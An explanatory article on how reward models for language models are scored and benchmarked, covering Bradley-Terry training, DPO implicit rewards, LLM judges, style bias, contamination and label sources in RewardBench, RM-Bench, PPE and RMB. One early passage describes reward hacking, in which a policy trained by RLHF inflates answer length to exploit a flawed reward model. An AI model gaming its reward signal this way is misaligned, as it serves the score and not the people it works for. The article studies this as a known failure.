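# Benchmarking reward models: accuracy, stability and consistency across chat, reasoning and safety tasks

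## What a reward model does and what its benchmarks measure

A reward model takes a prompt with one or more answers written by a language model, and outputs either a numerical score for each answer or a choice of the best one. Developers use it in place of a judgement they cannot collect millions of times, usually a person's opinion of which answer is better, but sometimes a fact such as whether a program runs.

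A benchmark for reward models is a collection of prompts and answers with the better answer already marked, so a tester can grade each of the model's choices as right or wrong. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) released the first one, RewardBench, with their paper *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Until then, developers mostly tested on human votes held out from the training data. The voters disagreed so often that accuracy on these votes reached at most 60 to 70%.

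### Training a policy and picking an answer

Reward models have two main uses. The better known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model, the policy, to earn higher scores from a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model until it can follow instructions.
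2. They collect people's preferences between competing answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict those preferences.
3. The policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This loop runs over and over, often for thousands of batches.

The third step normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

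$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, called the reference model. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unrestrained policy soon produces text unlike that data.

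The other use, best-of-N sampling, does not require training the policy. The policy generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling.

The same flaw in a reward model does different damage in best-of-N sampling and in RLHF. Suppose the reward model scores long answers slightly too high. In best-of-N, it will sometimes pick a worse answer, but only from the N that the policy wrote. In RLHF, the policy is rewarded for length at every training step, and its answers can grow longer for as long as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

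### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Three kinds of reward model appear in benchmarks: scalar models, the implicit reward of a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and generative models. A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. Developers usually build it by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into that number.

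The training data are pairs: a chosen answer (the better one) and a rejected answer to the same prompt. To get from pairs to scores, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can take any value, gives

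$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, that means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead and keeps growing as it falls behind.

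A worked example helps. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, took a prompt about Schrödinger's cat and scored three answers with a public reward model. The correct answer, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. A longer answer that wrongly says "entanglement" got 4.66. The gap is $4.48-4.66=-0.18$, and

$$\sigma(-0.18)=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.18}}\approx 0.455$$

So the formula gives the correct answer a 45.5% chance of being preferred. The loss on this pair would be about 0.79, slightly higher than for a coin flip, and a training step would raise the correct answer's score and lower the other's. The 45.5% is only an illustration, because this reward model belongs to a family that, according to *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), combines separate scores for several attributes of an answer into one number. The gaps between these combined scores are not guaranteed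 to match how often people would prefer one answer to the other.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 45.5%. The amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions imply the same preferences whenever they differ only by a function of the prompt. A reward model could therefore add 50 points to every answer about physics and none to answers about cooking without changing the loss. Scores of 4.48 on one prompt and 3.10 on another don't show which answer is better, so the standard benchmark item compares answers to the same prompt. A score of 4.48 is also not a probability of being correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that any application needing a real confidence level, such as a safety filter with a cut-off, has to add a separate calibration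 step.

### The implicit reward of a DPO model

Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on chosen and rejected answers without first building a separate reward model. The trained policy can still serve as a reward model, because its probabilities can be used to score answers.

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective above. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy under that objective is

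$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In other words, take the reference model's probabilities, raise those of high-reward answers, lower those of low-reward ones, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

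The awkward part is $Z(x)$. It is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt have the same $Z(x)$, so when a tester subtracts one reward from the other, the term cancels:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

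Suppose the trained policy gives answer A three times the probability that the reference model gave it, and answer B twice. With $\beta=0.1$, A scores about 0.04 higher than B, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 51% preference for A. A scores higher even if B is still the more probable answer under the policy, because the score depends on the factor by which training changed each answer's probability.

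Scoring a DPO model therefore requires probabilities from both the policy and the reference model, and the reference model is not always public. When it is missing, Liu and colleagues set $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to 1 and rank answers by the policy's probability alone. This different quantity tends to favour short answers, because every additional word lowers the probability of the whole answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, raise the more basic objection that the formula holds for the optimal policy, which nobody has. In practice the current policy is used instead, so the score also reflects the wording that policy tends to produce.

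### Generative reward models

A generative reward model, or LLM judge, is a language model that writes out a judgement before giving a score or verdict. The tester puts instructions, the prompt and the answers into one text and takes the verdict from the model's reply. Lambert reprints well-known instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Under these instructions, the judge must compare two answers, give a short explanation, ignore the answers' order and length, and finish with a code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

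With some models, the tester skips the written reasons and uses the probability of a particular word, such as "yes", as the score. A judge can rate one answer at a time (pointwise) or choose between two (pairwise). The choice matters enough that *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested each generative model both on single ratings and on picking the best of four, and reported the better result.

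The arithmetic in the previous sections does not apply to written ratings. A judge's "7 out of 10" is not a Bradley-Terry score, so a two-point lead does not correspond to a fixed probability that the higher-rated answer is preferred. But a judge's written reasons let a tester read why an answer lost, which a scalar model's score does not show.

### Ranking accuracy

All three kinds of model can produce an ordering of answers to one prompt, and the basic benchmark score uses only that. Ranking accuracy is the share of test items on which the reward model puts the chosen answer above every rejected one. For a test set $D$, where each item has a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a set of rejected answers $Y_r$,

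$$\text{ranking accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,Y_r)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[r(x,y_c)>\max_{y\in Y_r} r(x,y)\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For a judge that gives verdicts without scores, the item counts as 1 when the judge picks the answer labeled "chosen".

The cat prompt shows how much accuracy depends on the way answers are grouped into items. It had a third answer, identical to the correct one except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and the reward model scored it 4.47. If each rejected answer is paired separately with the correct one, the model gets one pair right (4.48 against 4.47) and one wrong (4.48 against 4.66), so its accuracy is 50%. If both rejected answers are in the same item, the model gets that item wrong and its accuracy is 0%. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with one rejected answer, as in RewardBench,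 and 25% of the time with three, as in most of RewardBench 2.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5, even though under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.01 implies barely more than a 50% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred.

### Accuracy, stability and consistency

Accuracy is measured on one wording of each prompt and answer, presented in one way. Stability and consistency describe how a reward model behaves when the presentation changes but the better answer stays the same.

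A reward model is stable if its judgment stays the same when the input is reworded or reformatted. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) calls this property robustness. It mostly compares rankings, rather than raw scores, before and after the edit, because stray quotation marks around an answer might fairly lower its score for style, but adding them to both answers should not change which one ranks higher.

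Here is a made-up test with four items. Each cell gives the score of the chosen answer, then that of the rejected one.

| Item | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 / 1.4 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.3 |

This reward model is 100% accurate on the original wording but only 50% accurate on the reworded items, because items 2 and 4 flipped. The first column alone would not reveal this drop. Wu and colleagues found a similar drop in a real model, whose accuracy on maths problems fell from above 95% to 73% when they swapped the formats in which the right and wrong solutions stated their final answers.

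Consistency means giving the same verdict on the same answers when their order, the judgement format or the run changes. A judge that picks A when A is listed first and B when B is listed first contradicts itself. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% on a benchmark that always listed the chosen answer first. A scalar model cannot make this error because it scores each answer separately.

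A reward model can be stable and consistent without being accurate. For example, a model that always picks the longer answer will make the same choice when the answers are reordered, and usually when typos are added, but it will be wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

### The steps of a benchmark

Building and running a benchmark goes roughly in this order:

1. Collect prompts that resemble the intended use. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 and kept 1,865.
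2. Write or generate competing answers to each prompt, at least one good and one bad.
3. Label the better answer, by human vote, by another model's judgement or by an automatic check such as a unit test.
4. Run the reward model on every item and store its raw scores or verdicts.
5. Calculate ranking accuracy for each subject area, then decide how to average the areas.
6. Run the stress tests: reword the inputs, swap the order of the answers, and bring in answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.
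7. Check the scores against real use. This means running best-of-N or RLHF with several reward models and seeing whether the ones with higher scores yield better answers, which for RLHF Malik and colleagues found to be only partly true.

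## Choosing prompts and writing the competing answers

The difference between a benchmark item's good answer and its worse one determines what the item tests. If the worse answer is gibberish, almost any reward model will get the item right. If the worse answer contains a factual mistake but is also shorter and plainer than the good one, the tester can't tell whether a reward model chose correctly because of the mistake or because of the length or formatting.

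### The pairs in RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 items, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Lambert and colleagues took most of the prompts from existing tests of language models and sorted the items into four sections:

| Section | Items | Source of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answers from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of open-ended chat |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench answers with similar ratings, and trick questions from LLMBar |
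| Safety | 740 | Refusals paired with harmful answers, and helpful answers paired with needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 447 maths problems and 984 programming tasks |

In 290 of the 358 Chat pairs, a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. In the easiest 100 of these, the chosen answer came from GPT-4 Turbo, which beat a reference model 97.7% of the time on AlpacaEval, and the rejected answer came from Alpaca 7B, which won 26.5% of the time. The remaining 68 Chat pairs use MT-Bench answers. GPT-4 had rated the chosen answer 9 or 10 out of 10 and the rejected answer 5 or lower.

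LLMBar, a test for LLM judges, supplies 419 of the Chat Hard items. In its largest group, the rejected answer is a good response to a slightly different instruction, such as one about baking powder when the user asked about baking soda. The Reasoning section pairs working programs with buggy ones. For maths problems, it pairs reference solutions with a model's wrong solutions, which also differ in format.

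Lambert and colleagues checked pairs by hand and preferred a smaller benchmark to one with contradictory labels. But they also told checkers not to skip an item just because the choice was hard, since that would have made the benchmark artificially easy. They discarded about 10% of the MT-Bench answers, some for factual errors.

A fifth section, the "prior sets", holds about 17,000 pairs from the test portions of four older preference datasets. In many of these pairs, the label only records which answer people liked, and the rejected answer has no specific mistake. The section counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score because its labels are noisy and its tasks are poorly defined. Some reward models, such as UltraRM-13b, were also trained on other portions of the same datasets, which gives them an advantage.

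### The trouble with pairing a strong model and a weak one

These pairs are easy to make because nobody has to write or find a mistake. But the two answers usually differ in much more than quality. One candidate pair for the Chat section asked how to make chocolate chip cookies. GPT-4 Turbo's answer had an ingredient list, ten numbered steps and a closing note about sugar. Alpaca 7B's answer was a single paragraph, and its recipe called for 16 chocolate chips. Lambert and colleagues dropped the pair because both recipes contained errors. If they had kept it, a reward model could have chosen correctly just by favouring numbered lists.

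One group of 95 pairs controls for length. The chosen answers come from Llama 2 Chat 70B and average 1,790 characters, while the rejected ones come from Guanaco 13B and average 1,774. More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on these pairs, so they weren't relying on length alone, though they could have been relying on wording or layout.

The results on Chat Hard suggest that some reward models favor answers that respond to the wrong instruction. Starling-RM-34B got 92% of the MT-Bench pairs in that section right, but only 31% of the LLMBar pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a related instruction. The two answers in these pairs often have a similar style, so style offers little help. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would have scored about 50%, so something about the off-topic answers must have led Starling-RM-34B to score them higher.

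### How RM-Bench builds an item

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to remove the difference between authors. GPT-4o writes both answers to most prompts, and the rejected answer contains a subtle error. An item takes four steps to build:

1. Take a prompt from an existing test, such as AlpacaEval for chat or HumanEvalPack for code.
2. Produce one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, GPT-4o writes a correct answer and then a version with a factual error planted in it. For maths and code, it answers the same question many times, and the developers keep one success and one failure.
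3. Check both answers, by hand for chat and with known final answers or unit tests for maths and code. Drop the prompt if either answer fails the check.
4. Rewrite each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists).

GPT-4o's answers are detailed and formatted to begin with, so in the fourth step the model first strips the formatting and then summarises what is left. The result is three chosen and three rejected answers per prompt. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) gives the total as 1,327 items, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' own statistics: 129 for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for maths and 228 for code. (Their text also mentions 183 chat items, which doesn't fit that total.)

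The safety items partly break the one-author rule. In 284 of them, the right response is a refusal, and a separate, uncensored model wrote the harmful answer. A reward model could again tell the two answers apart by their authors' styles, although harmful content is usually easy to spot.

The choice of prompts also limits what the chat score measures. Liu and colleagues removed 286 AlpacaEval prompts that don't depend on factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?". The remaining items test whether a reward model detects false statements, but not whether it can identify a kind or funny reply.

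The Schrödinger's cat answers show how the design separates content from style. A word that made the physics wrong lowered the score by only 0.01 points, while adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" raised it by 0.19.

### The style matrix

With three styles on each side, every item yields nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues arrange the accuracies in a 3×3 matrix. The numbers below are invented:

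| Chosen answer | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70% | 45% | 36% |
| Detailed | 86% | 72% | 54% |
| Markdown | 94% | 81% | 74% |

Write $A_{ij}$ for the accuracy in row $i$ and column $j$. The three difficulty levels are averages over different parts of the matrix:

$$\text{Easy}=\frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3}=\frac{86+94+81}{3}=87$$

$$\text{Normal}=\frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3}=\frac{70+72+74}{3}=72$$

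$$\text{Hard}=\frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}=\frac{45+36+54}{3}=45$$

In the Easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In the Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style, and in the Hard ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The average over all nine cells is 68%, but the gap between Easy and Hard is 42 points.

In such a matrix, a reward model that always picked the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. One that ignored style would score about the same in all nine cells. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore measures reliance on style, while Normal accuracy better indicates whether the model detects errors.

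Style still has some effect on Normal, though. In the chat items, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (word pieces) and the detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for length lowers accuracy even in Normal. The style contrast also varies by subject. Chosen chat answers grow from 40 tokens in concise form to 423 in Markdown, but chosen code answers grow only from 503 to 664.

### RM-Bench scores since 2024

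Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy on Hard was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. The paper's abstract describes 46.6% as an average, but the model's average was 70.1%.

Newer models have surpassed those numbers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 86.5% on Hard for a model of the same size, trained on 26 million selected preference pairs, and 93.5% for an experimental variant. Progress has been uneven, however. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a range of LLM judges, scalar models and generative reward models, but not the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Their own 8-billion-parameter generative model had the best average, 75.7%.

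Several groups have tried to remove style bias from a reward model without collecting new preference data. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They generated 500 answers in both Markdown and plain text, found the ten features that responded most reliably to Markdown, and set those features to zero while the reward model scored answers. Across six reward models, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal fell by 1.0.

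Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted the training data instead. They estimated how each preference pair affected the model's errors on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, gave more weight to pairs they expected to improve Hard accuracy, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. Because they tuned the weights for RM-Bench, the Hard gain partly reflects fitting to that test. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

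A third method edits only the last layer of a scalar reward model. This layer computes the score as $w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the model's internal state, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, estimate a direction $C$ in which $h$ moves as an attribute such as length increases. They then subtract part of $w$ along that direction:

$$w' = w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

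With $\lambda=1$, movement along $C$ no longer affects the score. Smaller values remove part of the effect. For each new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most influence the scores, without using the labels. The method raised mean Hard accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%.

The table compares some of these results by difficulty:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Source |
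|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| Same model, ten Markdown features set to zero | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| Same model, cruder correction | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| Same design, reweighted training data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | Wang and colleagues |
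| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

The corrected models score higher on Hard and lower on Easy, with little change on Normal. They rely less on style but are no better at spotting errors. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the same trade-off for earlier corrections of length bias. Skywork-Reward-V2, by contrast, scores about 20 points higher on Normal than the 2024 model.

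The third row shows why a tester shouldn't report Hard accuracy alone. The cruder correction subtracts the average difference between the model's activity on Markdown and plain text. The corrected model scores a high 81.5% on Hard, but it favours plain answers and barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones when the styles match. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some corrections for length overshoot in a similar way, leaving reward models that prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

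A model that scores well on Hard may also do poorly on style differences that arise in ordinary use. Liu, Miao and colleagues built a second test from real human votes, using pairs in which style conflicts with the vote. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller relative of the model in the last row, scored 60.0% on RM-Bench Hard but 22.9% on this test. Some of that drop may come from voters who were wrong to reject the more polished answer.

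### Natural and planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that a developer deliberately puts into an answer, by hand or by instructing a model to make one. A natural error is a mistake a model makes while trying to answer correctly. RM-Bench has planted errors in chat and natural ones in maths and code. RewardBench 2 also uses both kinds, sometimes within one subset.

Planting errors lets the developer control how the two answers differ. The two cat answers differ by one word, so a wrong choice is easy to diagnose. Planting also works on prompts that a strong model would almost always answer correctly. But planted errors may not resemble the ones a reward model has to score when it is used to train a policy, and planting can leave traces. The extra length of RM-Bench's wrong chat answers may be one. Planting also isn't always reliable. Of 519 chat prompts, 129 made it into the final benchmark.

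Natural errors are closer to real use, because best-of-N and RLHF both use a reward model to compare a policy's genuine attempts at an answer. To find these errors, developers have to sample repeatedly and discard every prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Some benchmarks draw 32 answers per prompt from one model. RM-Bench kept 228 of 984 code prompts. The remaining problems are moderately difficult for GPT-4o, and a stronger model might make few errors on them. A natural wrong answer can also differ from the correct one in many places, which makes it harder to see what the reward model missed.

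The same reward model can score very differently on the two kinds of error. RewardBench's code items pair a correct program with a buggy version that often differs by only one or two tokens. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.2% on the Reasoning section, which weights maths and code equally, so it must have got at least 92% of the code pairs right. RM-Bench draws its code prompts from the same collection but uses GPT-4o's failures as the wrong answers, and the reward model averaged 54.5% there.

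Style bias explains only part of that drop. The 54.5% is the mean of Easy, Normal and Hard, and Hard was 30.7%, so Easy and Normal averaged about 66%. If Normal was no higher than Easy, it was at most about 66%, still far below 92%. The selection of harder problems probably accounts for some of the rest, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of natural errors. It does show that catching small planted bugs is poor evidence that a reward model can catch the real bugs a policy writes.

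### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test material also appears in the training data of a reward model or of the language model it was built from. RewardBench and RM-Bench are exposed to it because they reuse public prompts from AlpacaEval, HumanEvalPack, XSTest and other tests.

Reused prompts cause a second problem when researchers check whether a benchmark predicts the quality of a trained policy. Liu and colleagues took many of their safety prompts from XSTest and also used XSTest to measure the safety of policies, so some of the agreement between the benchmark scores and the policy scores could come from the shared prompts. Malik and colleagues make this objection to reused prompts in general.

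Training data can overlap with a benchmark without anyone intending it. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models trained on about 80,000 public preference pairs, one of which reached first place on RewardBench. The RewardBench team then told the researchers that about 5,000 prompts in one of their sources, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model, had generated those prompts from an almost empty conversation. The RewardBench team suspected that the model's training data included the benchmark's prompts and that the model was reproducing them.

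The team's checking script flags runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words that appear in both datasets. It would flag "Can you tell me how to make chocolate chip cookies?" and "Please tell me how to make chocolate chip cookies for a party" because they share a run of eight words. It would miss a rewording such as "What's a good recipe for cookies with chocolate in them?" It can also flag harmless matches, such as two unrelated programming tasks that open with the same stock phrase.

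Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran the script on their own data and on two other popular collections:

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

Version 0.2 corrects the dataset by removing the flagged Magpie Ultra pairs. The problem extended well beyond Skywork, since developers had used the other two collections to train many of the leaderboard's models.

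After retraining on the corrected data, the smaller model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger one's from 93.8% to 94.3%. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. One explanation is that the overlap involved prompts, not whole labelled pairs. Training on a prompt with different answers doesn't teach a reward model which of the benchmark's answers is the chosen one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs may have favoured different qualities from those RewardBench favours, but they didn't test this. The changes are also small enough that ordinary variation between training runs could have produced them. The result is weak evidence that this overlap did little harm, and it is little guide to datasets that also contain a benchmark's answers.

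Even if the training data and the benchmark share no text, a score can become misleading when developers keep choosing whichever training data does best on the benchmark. After further filtering, the Skywork team's larger model reached 96.8% on RewardBench. The team held that version back, partly because they couldn't tell whether it was a better reward model or had overfitted to the benchmark.

### Unseen prompts and overlap checks

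The main remedy is to write or collect prompts that nobody has published. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots and agreed to share. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. Of the remaining prompts, the 450 on safety are less protected because they build on a public dataset, CoCoNot. The developers wrote the other 102 themselves.

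Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The new prompts don't account for the whole drop, because RewardBench 2 also has harder subjects, and most of its items have three rejected answers instead of one.

Once the benchmark is published, its unseen prompts can end up in training data, as AlpacaEval's did, either by direct copying or through a language model that has memorised them. The check against twenty other tests doesn't cover this, because it compares the benchmark with tests of policies, not with any particular reward model's training data. Anyone who trains a reward model therefore has to check their own training data for overlap with the benchmark's prompts and answers, and repeat the check whenever they add a new source. A developer with enough resources can also keep some items private and compare scores on the public and private sets. If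 the two sets are equally difficult, a reward model that does much better on the public items has probably benefited from exposure to them.

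## Deciding which answer is better: human votes, model labels and automatic checks

Ranking accuracy is only as good as a benchmark's labels, because a wrong label costs a point to any reward model that chooses correctly. The three sources of labels differ in what they measure, what they cost and how they fail:

| | Human votes | Model labels | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label records | Which answer a person liked more | Which answer a language model rated higher under written instructions | Whether an answer passes a test |
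| Cost | High for paid experts, low when users of a chat site vote for free | Low, a few model calls per item | Very low once someone has written the test |
| Typical errors | Haste, missed factual mistakes, a taste for length | A taste for familiar writing, mistakes shared with the models under test | Lucky guesses, incomplete tests, right answers in an unexpected format |
| Best use | Open-ended chat | Large sets on many topics, with people checking a sample | Maths, code and instructions that a program can verify |

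### Human votes in PPE

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with one set of human votes and one set of automatically checked answers. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or for a tie.

The developers drew 50,000 of these contests, balanced so that 20 popular models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, then kept a sample of 16,038. The votes come from 6,120 people. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and a little over half are in English.

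These voters asked their own questions and wanted the answers, so their votes are a good record of what users like. But each label is one untrained person's opinion, and nobody checked whether the winning answer was true. The votes also favour longer answers. Always picking the longer answer matches 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than the trained reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which matches 59.1%. The best scalar reward model in the comparison matches 66.6%, and a group of LLM judges matches 68.6%. Longer answers may often deserve to win because they contain more useful detail, but we can't tell from the votes alone how often that is the reason.

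Averaging cancels out much of the noise in single votes. As a judge, GPT-4o matched only 67.7% of individual votes, yet its ranking of the 20 models was almost the same as the voters' (a rank correlation of 0.96). Each model appears in about 1,600 contests, so one careless vote hardly affects its rank. Ranking accuracy scores every vote separately, so the noise doesn't cancel out in the same way.

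### Automatic checks in PPE

For the second set, the developers used tests whose answers a program can mark:

1. Take up to 500 prompts from each of five tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (advanced science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit).
2. Have a language model answer each prompt 32 times. Do this with four different models.
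3. Mark every answer right or wrong with the test's own checker.
4. Drop prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and most of those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers are right.
5. Keep up to 128 prompts per model from each test.

This left 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, 81,760 in total. One model wrote all 32 answers to a given prompt, so a reward model can't identify the right ones by which model wrote them. To include LLM judges, which can't easily compare 32 answers at once, the developers also drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.

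The scorer that always picks the longer answer averages 46% on these pairs. It gets 31% on the programming pairs, so the longer program is usually the broken one. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which lost to that scorer on human votes, averages 64%, the third-best result in the comparison. A reward model's rank can therefore depend heavily on where the labels came from.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. A program can pass its unit tests and fail on an input that nobody tested. A multiple-choice answer can be right by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right in about 8 of 32 attempts, so the prompt passes the 10% rule. The benchmark then treats a response with nonsensical reasoning and the correct letter as the better answer. Checks also don't measure clarity or tone. Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one,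 which is reasonable for an exam question but doesn't help compare two wedding speeches.

### Why PPE has no LLM labels

Frick and colleagues avoided LLM labels because the judge's preferences can influence them, even when people verify the labels afterwards. A person who sees a plausible verdict may accept it without comparing the answers independently. PPE also tests LLM judges alongside scalar reward models, so using labels from one of those judges would give that judge an unfair advantage.

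The developers also avoided expert annotators, preferring many ordinary voters to a few specialists. This protects the benchmark from any one person's taste, but it means no one qualified checks the voted set for subtle errors in medical or legal answers. The automatic checks fill part of that gap in subjects where a checker exists. Frick and colleagues also compared both sets of labels with the quality of policies trained using nine reward models.

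### How GPT-4 labelled RMB

Another benchmark, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), relies on LLM labels. It was designed to cover 49 kinds of request, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with more than 17,000 pairs. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and 14 language models wrote the answers.

GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in two steps. It first read the prompt and a general description of helpfulness or harmlessness, and listed up to five features that a good answer to this prompt should have. It then scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, with half points allowed, according to how many of the features it had. For each prompt, the developers paired answers with different scores, but left out pairs with a gap of 2.5 or more because they would be too easy.

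Three people then compared the answers in 200 sampled pairs, with no ties allowed. The developers also built a separate set of pairs on which all three people had agreed:

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, sampled pairs | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| People and each other | 70% | 86% |
| GPT-4 and people, unanimous pairs | 84.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4 without the feature list, unanimous pairs | 76.0% | 85.6% |

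On helpfulness, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This is the best argument for LLM labels, since a second human annotator would have done no better and cost far more. On harmlessness, people agreed with each other more often than with GPT-4. The feature list clearly improved the labels.

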